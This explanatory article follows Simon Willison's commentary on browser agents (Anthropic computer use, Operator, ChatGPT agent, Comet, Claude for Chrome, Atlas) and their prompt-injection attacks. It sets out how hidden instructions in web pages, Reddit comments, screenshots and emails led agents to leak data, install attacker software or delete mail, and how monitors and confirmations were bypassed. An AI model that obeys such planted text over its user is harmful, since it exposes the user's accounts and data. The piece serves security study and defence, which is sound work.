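# Simon Willison on browser agents: Operator, Comet, Atlas and computer use

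## Prompt injection and the first computer-use agent, to January 2025

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. The user asks for an outcome, such as a restaurant booking or a grocery order, and a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) works through the websites. Computer use is a broader ability in which the model operates a whole computer from screenshots, using the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released computer use in public beta in October 2024. OpenAI's Operator and Perplexity's Comet followed in 2025.

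Willison is an independent software developer who co-created the web framework Django and has blogged since 2002. He named prompt injection, the attack that makes browser agents dangerous, and security professionals still start from his account of it. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, linked to Willison's original post and recommended a design rule that came out of one of his online discussions. Willison gets early access to many AI products but reports taking money from an AI vendor only once, when OpenAI paid for his time at a product preview.

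### What a browser agent does

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the loop in which a browser agent usually runs. The user states a task once, at the start. A program wrapped around the model converts the current page into something the model can read, and the model returns one or more actions, such as a click, some typing or a new address. The program performs those actions in a real browser and sends the resulting page back to the model. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. A computer-use system works the same way, except that the model receives a screenshot and returns the coordinates of where to click.

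Browser agents are convenient mostly because they work in a browser that is already logged in. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request so that the site recognizes the user without asking for the password again. An agent working in that browser can use all of these logged-in sessions. It can read the user's email, look up old orders and post under the user's name, and each site treats its requests as the user's own. An agent can't answer email without those sessions, though it can still do research on public pages.

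The agent also carries information between sites. Ordinary browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site's page from reading another site's pages, so a dubious recipe site in one tab can't read the bank statement in the next. An agent can read the statement, keep it in its working history and type it into the recipe site. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five browsers with built-in agents and found that data crossed this way even when nobody was attacking. In their example, a page displays part of another site inside a frame. The user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box, and the agent includes the framed site's content because it summarizes everything visible.

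### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is an attack in which text the model reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the model then follows. In 2022, developers building on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, would write an instruction ("translate this into French"), paste the user's text after it and send both as one string. Riley Goodside showed that if the pasted text contained its own instruction, GPT-3 could follow that instead. Shortly afterwards, on 12 September, Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security hole, and named it after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

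Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. In a 2022 post, Willison hoped that language models could similarly have one slot for instructions and another for the material to work on. One OpenAI model already had two such slots, but text in the second could still override the instructions. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate slots looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

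The difficulty lies in how the text reaches the model. When a user asks an agent to summarize a page, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model then predicts what should come next. Developers put one set of tags around the user's words and another around outside content, and they train the model to give the user's words more authority. But those tags are tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model more likely to follow the right part without guaranteeing that it will. If the page contains a sentence phrased like a request from the user, the most probable next output may be an action that carries it out.

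*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence about what happens inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Because the wording never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tested it on text that sounded like a user but sat inside the tags for outside content. For three of the models, the classifier put the probability that this was user text between 79 and 88 percent, when it should have been near zero if tags governed the model's internal state. This measure of role confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where confusion was lowest to 70 percent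 where it was highest.

But models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In one of the same paper's experiments, plain injections worked 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues think this resistance comes mostly from memory of familiar attacks, since skilled human testers still succeed nearly 100 percent of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

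David C accepts the diagnosis but objects to the name, because "injection" leads engineers to expect a fix like the one for databases. He doubts that one will ever arrive, since a language model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. He prefers an older term from computer security, the "confused deputy", which is a program that holds authority from one party and lets another party direct it. Hossen retells the original case, in which a compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. A browser agent gets its authority from the user's logged-in session but can take direction from whatever page is on the screen.

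David C concluded from Willison's discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has just read a stranger's web page would then have no access to the user's mailbox, because a stranger has none. This rule would make the agent much safer by removing a good part of what people want it for.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination in an AI agent of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally (Willison 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to fetch the user's private data and send it to the attacker, which is called exfiltration.

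In a hypothetical attack, a user has a mail account open in one tab and asks the agent to summarize a product review in another. The reviewer has hidden an instruction in the text to find the latest message from the user's bank and pass on its contents. The mailbox is the private data, which the agent can open because the browser is logged in, and the review is the untrusted content. The agent can send the data out through almost any web request, because a web address can contain the stolen text and the attacker's server records every address that visitors request. The user may see only a decent summary of the review.

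Other AI products can often give up one of the three. Willison lists well over a dozen assistants in which researchers had found holes of this kind since April 2023, and he notes that the vendors promptly closed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route out. That repair comes much harder to a browser agent, which exists to visit addresses and fill in forms. Its maker sells the logged-in accounts, the open web and the ability to act on it as features. (An inbox even supplies two parts by itself, since it holds private messages and anyone can add to it.)

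The remaining option is to filter out the attacks, which Willison distrusts. Companies that sell filters tend to advertise that they catch about 95 percent of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". He argues that an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endlessly many ways, so a filter that stops most of them still lets many through. This seems right for a determined attacker who can keep trying. It's less clear what it implies about an ordinary user's risk on a typical day, which Willison's post doesn't estimate.

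The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who hijacks an agent can also make it buy something, delete something or run a program, none of which requires access to private data. The attack on Anthropic's computer use soon after its release, eight months before Willison coined the phrase, was of this kind.

### Anthropic's computer use

Anthropic released computer use to developers on 22 October 2024, with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and error-prone, and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the model completed 14.9 percent, about twice the score of the next-best system. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* put the human score at 72.36 percent. While staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally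 stopped one long recording and lost the footage, and another time it left a coding task to look through photographs of Yellowstone.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains why the company released the feature in that state. It argues that models would soon be more capable and more dangerous, so it was better to address the safety problems of computer use while the stakes were low than to first add the ability to a model that already posed serious risks. The post names prompt injection as one of those problems. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on early users keeping the stakes low.

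Willison tried the feature on the day it came out. *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) explained that Anthropic supplied only the model, so developers had to provide the computer it controlled. He used the company's demonstration kit, which ran a Linux desktop inside a container, an isolated environment on his Mac. His first request, to visit his website and search for pelicans, worked on the first try. Claude then compiled and ran two small C programs, installed a video tool and ran counting queries against his blog's database. It failed badly at a Sudoku, filling squares with numbers that broke the rules. He thought the most important advance was the model's ability to return exact coordinates from a screenshot, which earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do reliably.

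Willison also wrote that the feature had "very obvious safety and security concerns", which Anthropic also acknowledged. He quoted a red box in Anthropic's documentation warning that Claude would in some circumstances follow commands it found in content, even against the user's instructions.

The next day Willison posted Anthropic's fuller advice. The company had trained the new models on examples of prompt injection to make them more resistant, though it gave no figure for how often attacks still succeeded. For computer use Anthropic recommended further precautions:

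- run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one
- limit its access to sensitive data
- restrict its internet access to the domains the task requires
- keep a human in the loop for sensitive tasks

This advice is sound when judged against the trifecta. Less data means less to steal, and a short list of permitted sites reduces both the hostile text coming in and the ways to send data out. The virtual machine limits damage to the computer, and the human is there to catch whatever gets through. A developer testing software could accept all four precautions, but a consumer who wants an agent in their everyday browser, signed in to their mail and shopping accounts, has already given up the first three.

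Anthropic has not withdrawn the advice since. Its 2026 documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes an added layer of classifiers, programs that scan each screenshot for likely injections and prompt the model to check whether an instruction really came from the user. Anthropic says the precautions "remain important even with these classifiers in place" and that using the tool in applications that require a login still raises the risk.

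### The first attack

Within a few days, security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that a web page could make Claude install a program that hands control of the computer to an attacker. *ZombAIs*, his account on Embrace The Red, reports that his first attempts failed. They relied on the agent's command line, and Claude balked at untrusted addresses and other signs of danger. He then tried a plain request on the page, of the kind that fools people. Claude downloaded and ran the program, and the machine connected to Rehberger's server to receive commands.

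Claude refused when the request looked like an attack and complied when it looked like an ordinary task, which is roughly what one would expect if the model was recognizing familiar patterns rather than tracking who had asked. Claude also worked around obstacles on its own to run the file. In its launch post, Anthropic had praised this habit of correcting itself and trying again, but here the habit helped the attacker.

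Willison (2024) reported the demonstration on 25 October and wrote that it should surprise nobody who had been paying attention, though he found it "somewhat jarring" how easily it worked. It was a single demonstration, on a beta product and a machine Rehberger controlled, and he published no count of successes and failures. It therefore shows that the attack was possible and easy, but not how often it would have worked. Rehberger credited Anthropic with being open about the risk and blamed a "fundamental design problem" in AI agents generally. That view gained some support in August 2025, when he got the same result with the same attack on OpenHands, a different agent (Willison, *The Summer of Johann*).

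The episode soon reached a general audience through Gerrit De Vynck's Washington Post story about the industry's plans for agents, which IBJ reprinted as *AI’s next leap requires intimate access to your digital life*. Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez told De Vynck that the company was working on protections against such attacks. Willison argued that the problem went beyond one product because language models are "inherently gullible", and he asked how anyone could release agents to ordinary people "without enormous problems coming up". He predicted that people would want agents for work and personal tasks and would pay for them, and he called the potential "amazing" if one ignored safety, security and privacy. "I just don't see how we get past these problems," he said. When Willison (2025) linked to the story on 6 January, he wondered whether his skeptical tone of voice had come across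 in print.

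## Operator, ChatGPT agent and Comet, January to August 2025

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, seventeen days after Willison linked to the Washington Post story. It was a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. Anthropic had left developers to provide the computer, but OpenAI ran a Chrome browser on its own servers. The user watched it through the ChatGPT website, with a chat panel on one side and the live page on the other, and could take control at any point, for instance to type in card details at a checkout.

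Operator's browser ran remotely, which removed some of the danger. A hostile page couldn't use Operator to install a program on the user's own computer, and the browser started without being signed in to any of the user's accounts. But anyone who wanted Operator to handle their mail had to sign in to their mailbox in that browser. Operator then kept the cookies by default, so the account stayed signed in for later tasks.

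### Operator's defenses

On the day Operator launched, Willison called security the "million dollar question" and quoted OpenAI's answer. OpenAI had trained the model to recognize and ignore prompt injections. A second model, the monitor, watched the screen and paused Operator when something looked suspicious. OpenAI also ran a detection pipeline, in which software and human reviewers looked for odd patterns of access so that it could update the monitor within hours. All three defenses depend on recognizing attacks, so an attack that looks like ordinary web content can get past them.

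Operator also used action confirmations, which pause the agent until the user approves a step such as a purchase or a message. OpenAI introduced these mainly to catch the model's own mistakes. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model without safeguards made 13 errors on 100 everyday tasks. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then tested the finished model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and it asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that needed one. The test included no attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often a hijacked model would still ask.

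OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had each worked on some earlier version of the model. With no mitigations, 62 percent of them worked. Warnings in the model's instructions lowered this to 47 percent, and the rate for the final model was 23 percent, or about seven of the 31. OpenAI reviewed the failures by hand and judged only one concerning, which the monitor caught. In a separate test, the monitor detected all but one of 77 injection attempts from OpenAI's red-teaming sessions, in which testers play the attacker. The one it missed was borderline and hadn't worked on Operator. The monitor also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, about one in 300.

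These results are considerably better than the 23 percent suggests, but OpenAI was testing against attacks it already knew. After testers found new ones in a single session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate on the test attacks from 79 to 99 percent in one day. That update relied on testers sharing their attacks, which real attackers don't do.

"Color me skeptical," Willison wrote of the defenses. He expected "all kinds of novel successful prompt injection style attacks" once outsiders began to explore the product. He advised starting a fresh session for each task, so that Operator had no access to sites the user had signed in to before. For a purchase, the user should let Operator get as far as the checkout, then supply the payment details and wipe the session straight afterwards. This protects accounts the agent isn't signed in to, even if the model fails to recognize an attack,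 but the user has to remember to do it.

Three days later Willison added an example of the monitor at work, from a screenshot shared by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. The user had asked for a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request". The monitor detected the user's own caption on the screen, paused the task and prompted the user to confirm whether Operator should follow it as an instruction.

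### The February attack

In late January, Johann Rehberger, who had hijacked Anthropic's computer use three months earlier, obtained OpenAI's standing instructions for Operator. The model had to ignore any instructions on the screen and get confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a deletion. It didn't need confirmation for intermediate steps, so an attacker could avoid the check by doing the harm in a step that didn't look final.

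In February, Rehberger showed in *ChatGPT Operator* that text on a web page could make Operator leak private data. He planted the text on a public GitHub page, where strangers can write and developers are likely to send an agent. Operator read it, went to a Hacker News account that was already signed in, found the private email address and passed it to a site Rehberger controlled. It never asked for confirmation because it didn't treat the step that sent the data as a submission. Using his own test accounts, he got the same result on several other sites, including Booking.com, where the leaked details included a home address and a phone number.

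Some of the defenses held. When Rehberger tried to make Operator change something in an account, a confirmation request stopped it every time but one, early on, and he couldn't reproduce that exception. The monitor also caught some of his attempts. When he tried again a few days later, he found that it had not learned from them, although OpenAI had spoken of updates within hours. This was not a clean test, because he had improved his text in the meantime. He sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before publishing. The demonstrations kept working for roughly two of those weeks and then stopped, and OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed. Rehberger expected that more bypasses existed and advised against giving Operator access to a primary email account.

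Willison had predicted this kind of attack, and it happened within a month. As with the attack on computer use, no count of failures was reported, so there is little evidence of how often an ordinary user would have lost data. The attack does explain why Willison objected to Operator keeping cookies between sessions. The agent could reach the Hacker News account, which had nothing to do with the GitHub page, only because someone had signed in earlier and the session was still active. Users could erase the cookies by hand, he wrote, but "it's easy to forget that step". An agent that deleted them after each task could not have revealed the email address.

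In May OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3, a newer and much stronger model, but the reported safety results improved only slightly. Injections succeeded in 20 percent of the test scenarios, down from 23, and Operator prompted the user for confirmation in 94 percent of the cases where it should, up from 92 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI did not change the monitor, which it described as the primary layer of defense.

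### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI replaced Operator in July with ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with the company's research tool, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that prompt injection could do more harm than in earlier products because the agent had more tools. A hijacked session might reach a user's files as well as any sites they had signed in to.

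OpenAI tested how often the model alone resisted attacks, without the monitors and confirmations around it. On synthetic web pages read as text, it resisted 99.5 percent. The scenarios for the visual browser were harder, and OpenAI ran them on both versions of Operator too:

| Share of attacks resisted in the visual browser | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% | 82% |
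| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must go and fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The new agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring stray instructions but worse at protecting data. The model failed a third of the tests in the bottom row, which covers the sort of attack Rehberger had carried out. The full product would have done better, though OpenAI gave no matching figure for it. The agent scored 91 percent on confirmations overall and close to 100 percent for the most serious actions, such as completing a payment.

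OpenAI also added two deterministic restrictions, which ordinary software enforces no matter what an attacker persuades the model to do. It turned off ChatGPT's memory in agent sessions, so a web page couldn't extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user, and it let the terminal download only images and certain datasets. But OpenAI couldn't restrict the browser nearly as tightly without making the product useless, and Operator had leaked data through its browser.

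In *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) examined how the new agent identified itself to websites. He set up a page that logged the details of each visit and sent the agent there. Its browser identified itself as ordinary Chrome on a Mac, but the request also carried a cryptographic signature, which a website can check against a key that OpenAI publishes. A site can therefore reliably recognize the agent and block it. In February, Rehberger had asked whether websites should be able to keep even a well-meaning AI out of sensitive pages. A bank that blocked the agent from such pages would protect its customers from a hijacked agent without relying on the agent's judgment.

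The same experiment led Willison into a mistake. About a minute after the agent visited his page, Microsoft's Bing crawler requested it, and in a second trial the Russian search engine Yandex did the same. Nobody else should have known the addresses, so he concluded that ChatGPT agent was leaking them and posted that claim online. A reader, Jatan Loya, then asked whether he had enabled a feature of Cloudflare, the network service in front of his site, that alerts search engines to changed pages. He had enabled it, apparently some time before, and forgotten. Cloudflare, rather than OpenAI's agent, had told the search engines about the pages. Willison deleted his posts on Twitter and Bluesky, edited the one on Mastodon and rewrote the article to give the real cause.

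### Brave's attack on Comet

Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, put the agent into the browser that people use every day. Its users were probably already signed in to mail, shopping and banking, whereas Operator users had to sign in to each account again on OpenAI's machine.

Brave, which makes a competing browser, was building a similar agent for its assistant Leo and examined Comet for comparison. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025 that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's instructions. The model could then treat a sentence on the page as a request from the user.

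For their demonstration, they hid instructions in a Reddit comment. The user only opened the thread and clicked the button for a summary. Comet then looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, got a one-time login code from their open Gmail, and posted both in a Reddit reply. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account. The attacker didn't need a website or server, because the instructions and the stolen data were both posted on Reddit. Comet didn't need access to the user's email or Perplexity account to summarize the thread.

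Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared closed on 13 August, and Brave published its account on the 20th. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. But Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Brave had posted its update by 25 August, so Perplexity may have been describing a later repair.

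### The argument over the remedy

Brave proposed that the browser should separate the user's instructions from page content and always treat the page as untrusted. "If only it were that easy!" Willison replied on 25 August. A model receives both as one stream of tokens, and he wrote that nobody had demonstrated "a convincing and effective way of distinguishing between the two" in nearly three years of attempts. He pointed out that Brave's own planned agent faced the same problem as Comet, which Brave had just shown to be vulnerable. He strongly expected that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely".

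Willison was right about the separation, and work from October 2026 still supports him. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) finds that a model reading a flattened page cannot reliably tell a third party's content from the site's own. *SPIDES* (2026), a review of existing defenses for browser agents, finds none that protects comprehensively against prompt injection. Brave has also revised its post to be closer to his view. The post now says that the browser should keep instructions and page content apart when it sends them to the "backend", and that a model's output is potentially unsafe once it has read both.

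Besides separation, Brave's Chaikin and Sahib proposed independent checks that the agent's actions matched the user's request, confirmations before sensitive steps, and an agentic browsing mode isolated from normal browsing. Sahib defended these proposals in a Hacker News discussion, *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site*, calling the simpler measures "necessary, not sufficient" and isolation the most important. Sahib argued that a measure that catches 90 percent of the easy attacks is worth having as long as it isn't the only one. Critics in the thread answered that an attacker chooses the input, so average performance is the wrong thing to measure. One noted that even an isolated agent can leak whatever it sees, for instance through an image URL.

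Filters do stop careless attacks, which may be most of them, but a persistent attacker will get through. The harm then depends on how much the agent can reach, and isolation is the only one of Brave's proposals that reduces this. Brave later built its agent to run in a separate browser profile, without the cookies and logins of the user's normal one. This automates much of what Willison had told Operator users to do by hand, though a user who signs in to their mail inside the new profile exposes it again. A second model, which isn't given the raw page, compares the agent's actions with the user's request. By May 2026, Brave had opened the feature to testers in all its release channels, still switched off by default and with a warning that the safeguards don't eliminate prompt injection.

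In a Hacker News comment that Willison added to his post, Sahib also said that Brave knew of CaMeL, Willison's "personal favorite example of a credible approach". Researchers at Google DeepMind published this design in March 2025. It uses one model that receives only the user's request and writes a short program of steps, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where every value came from and applies fixed rules. If a user asks for a document to be sent to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes, an attacker who has tampered with the notes can substitute another address. The software can then stop to ask the user, because it has tracked the address to an untrusted source. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, admitted that he liked the design partly because it built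 on his own two-model proposal from 2023, which would not have stopped the substitution. His main reason was that it relies on proven ideas from security engineering instead of adding another AI filter.

CaMeL is hard to apply to browser agents, though, because its planning model must never see untrusted content, and a browser agent normally looks at the page before deciding where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might appear on the screen. A typical plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for the office-style tasks that CaMeL's designers had used to test it. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, and no page could add a step to the plan. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a step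 that the plan allowed. CaMeL's rules don't help much against this, because they can check an action like "send this email to that address", but a click at some point on the screen has no fixed meaning.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which each agent ran CaMeL correctly, but an attack still succeeded because text that one agent treated as untrusted reached the next as part of its instructions. They fixed this by adding a separate channel for untrusted data, but the system then completed fewer tasks.

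CaMeL depends on someone writing and maintaining its rules, and a person who has to approve too many exceptions starts approving everything. In June 2025 Willison regretted that it did not help end users. Application developers have to build it in, and a person using Comet in August 2025 had no way to turn it on.

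## Claude for Chrome and Atlas, August to November 2025

Anthropic announced its own agentic browser extension on 26 August 2025, just after Willison had called the idea "fatally flawed". Claude for Chrome worked in the user's existing browser, where it could see the page, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic first offered it to 1,000 Max plan subscribers and asked for testers whose setups weren't sensitive or safety-critical. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* described browser-using AI as "inevitable". It defended a small early release on the grounds that staff couldn't reproduce everything people do in a browser, or every attack they would meet there, so a pilot would show which protections worked.

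### Anthropic's attack tests

Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safety mitigations, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude was going through a user's inbox when it read an email, apparently from the user's employer, asking for the mailbox to be cleared out and claiming that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The attack required only an agent that could read a stranger's email and delete messages. It sent no data out of the mailbox, so the lethal trifecta doesn't describe it.

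Users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to each website, and Claude asked for confirmation before it published something, made a purchase or shared personal data. Anthropic also blocked some categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. It improved Claude's standing instructions on sensitive data and began testing classifiers for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. With the new mitigations, the attack success rate fell to 11.2 percent.

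Anthropic separately tested four types of attack specific to browsers. These attacks hide text where an agent will read it but a person probably won't, such as in an invisible form field or a tab's title. Their success rate fell from 35.7 percent to zero. But Anthropic had worked on mitigations for these attacks in particular, so the result is only weak evidence that other types of attack would fail.

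All the tests used autonomous mode, an experimental setting in which Claude skips most confirmations. By default Claude asks more often, so users would presumably have stopped some of the successful attacks, but the launch post includes no estimate of how many.

The site rules work even if an attack goes unrecognized. A hijacked Claude can't empty a bank account if the extension blocks the bank's website. But the rules would not have prevented the email deletion, because the attack arrived in a mailbox that the user had asked Claude to work on. Anthropic also advised users to keep Claude away from legal and medical sites, but left it to them to do so.

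In his own *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent a "catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He credited Anthropic for spending most of its announcement on the risks and thought its approach was "the most open-eyed I've seen yet", though still probably doomed. He also said he hated being "stop energy" on something people plainly wanted. He objected to the permissions and confirmations because they require ordinary users to make good security decisions, which he didn't think was reasonable to expect.

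### Is 99 percent a failing grade?

Willison has argued since a talk in May 2023 that 99 percent is a failing grade in application security. He explained why in September 2025, in a reply to an Economist article (Willison, 2025, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*). The article recommended that AI engineers work like Victorian engineers, who built in redundancy because they could not trust their iron. Willison mostly agreed, except on security. Weak iron fails by chance, but if 1 percent of attacks get through, an attacker will look for one of those.

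Even a low success rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Anthropic's 11.2 percent, six attempts give the attacker about a 51 percent chance. At the unmitigated rate of 23.6 percent, three attempts give 55 percent, so Anthropic's mitigations roughly doubled the number of tries an attacker needed for even odds. Even odds take 69 tries at 1 percent, and more than 860 at the rate of under 0.08 percent that Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now reports from internal tests.

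Real attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which measured how often strong attacks succeeded against an Anthropic model released in November 2025. The formula does fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred:

| Attempts | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Measured |
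|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

This is probably because some attacks work easily and others hardly ever do, which an average doesn't show. In the extreme case, 11.2 percent of Anthropic's test attacks would succeed every time and the rest never, so repeating them would gain the attacker nothing. The 51 percent figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps sending much the same thing, though it could be too low for one who learns from each failure.

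The measured figures still support Willison's view. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, read them to mean that against the best-scoring model, one attempt in 20 works, and an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds a third of the time. An attacker can also subscribe to the same product, test attacks on their own account until one works, and use only that one on the victim. Rehberger used test accounts this way to develop his attack on Operator.

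The maxim doesn't measure the risk to a particular user. Anthropic chose the 123 cases, and a different selection would have produced a different average. A user's risk also depends on how often their agent encounters an attack and what the agent can access. Someone who sends an agent to a few public pages may never encounter one. But an attacker can reach many agents. If a comment hijacks one agent in nine, and a thousand agents read it, the attacker can expect about 110 successes. A company that releases a browser agent to millions of people has to consider that total, even if each user's risk is small.

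### Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas, a complete browser built around ChatGPT, on 21 October 2025, at first only for Macs. Users could ask questions about the page they were reading in a chat panel beside it. In agent mode, a preview for paying subscribers, ChatGPT clicked and typed for them. The agent relied partly on ARIA tags, the labels that help screen readers describe pages to blind users. Operator had run on OpenAI's machines, but Atlas's agent worked in the user's own browser and could use accounts they were already logged in to.

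According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or open other applications or the user's files. It also could not read saved passwords, use autofill data or consult ChatGPT's memories, according to OpenAI's help page. It could use "browser memories", a separate optional record of what the user had looked at, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. On some sensitive sites, such as banking sites, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching.

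These limits rule out an attack like Rehberger's on computer use, in which Claude downloaded and ran a hostile program, but not one like Brave's on Comet, which only required opening some pages and posting a reply. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes a warning in the product that attackers might get through to "access your data, or take actions as you on logged in sites".

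Willison (2025), in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that the risks still felt "insurmountably high" and that he would not trust any of these products until security researchers had given them "a very thorough beating". As far as he could tell on launch day, the main defense was for the user to watch the agent at all times. He also found agent mode dull, comparing it to watching a first-time computer user learn to use a mouse. He had not yet found a use for it, though he didn't rule one out. Futurism's *Agent Grift* reported that the agent took ten minutes to put three items in an Amazon cart and 16 to look for flights, so a user who supervises it properly may save no time.

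Jesse Vincent, a software developer, shared Willison's worry and could not imagine giving such a browser the login for his bank or his email. Yet he was delighted with agent mode after a morning's use. He had it scroll through his Facebook feed, hiding ads and dismissing suggested posts, until only posts from people he followed were left. Doing this by hand had taken him most of an hour. The task still combined strangers' posts with a logged-in account, so it was not safe by Willison's standard. Vincent had decided he was willing to risk his Facebook account, a judgment based on how much he could lose, not on how likely an attack was.

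### More flaws in Comet and Fellou

On the day Atlas launched, Brave published a follow-up to its August disclosure about Comet, written by Chaikin and Sahib. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* showed that Comet could follow instructions hidden in an image. Comet let users ask about a screenshot of a page, and text too faint for a person to notice still reached the model, mixed in with the user's question. In Brave's demonstration, the hidden text made Comet fetch the user's email address from their Perplexity account and pass it on.

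Fellou, another browser with an agent, resisted some hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted input. When the user asked it to open the attacker's page, Fellou sent the page's content to its model, even though the user hadn't asked for a summary. The model then opened the user's Gmail and leaked the subject line of a recent message. Users therefore can't protect themselves from this attack by being careful about what they ask an agent to read.

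Brave had reported the Fellou flaw in August and the Comet one on 1 October. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether either company had fixed anything. He wrote that he remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a category, partly because researchers could produce such attacks so easily. Although Brave was planning its own agent, it concluded that agentic browsing would be "inherently dangerous" until safety improved across the field. In the meantime, it repeated its advice on isolation and wanted browsers to start agentic browsing only when the user explicitly asked.

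### Dane Stuckey's statement

Willison's biggest complaint about the Atlas launch was that OpenAI had said so little about prompt injection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, posted a long statement on Twitter the next day. Willison (2025) went through it point by point in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*.

Stuckey wrote that users should eventually be able to trust the agent as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague or friend. Willison found this an extraordinary standard and thought the comparison left out why people trust their friends. He would let a friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, but an AI system can't be held accountable.

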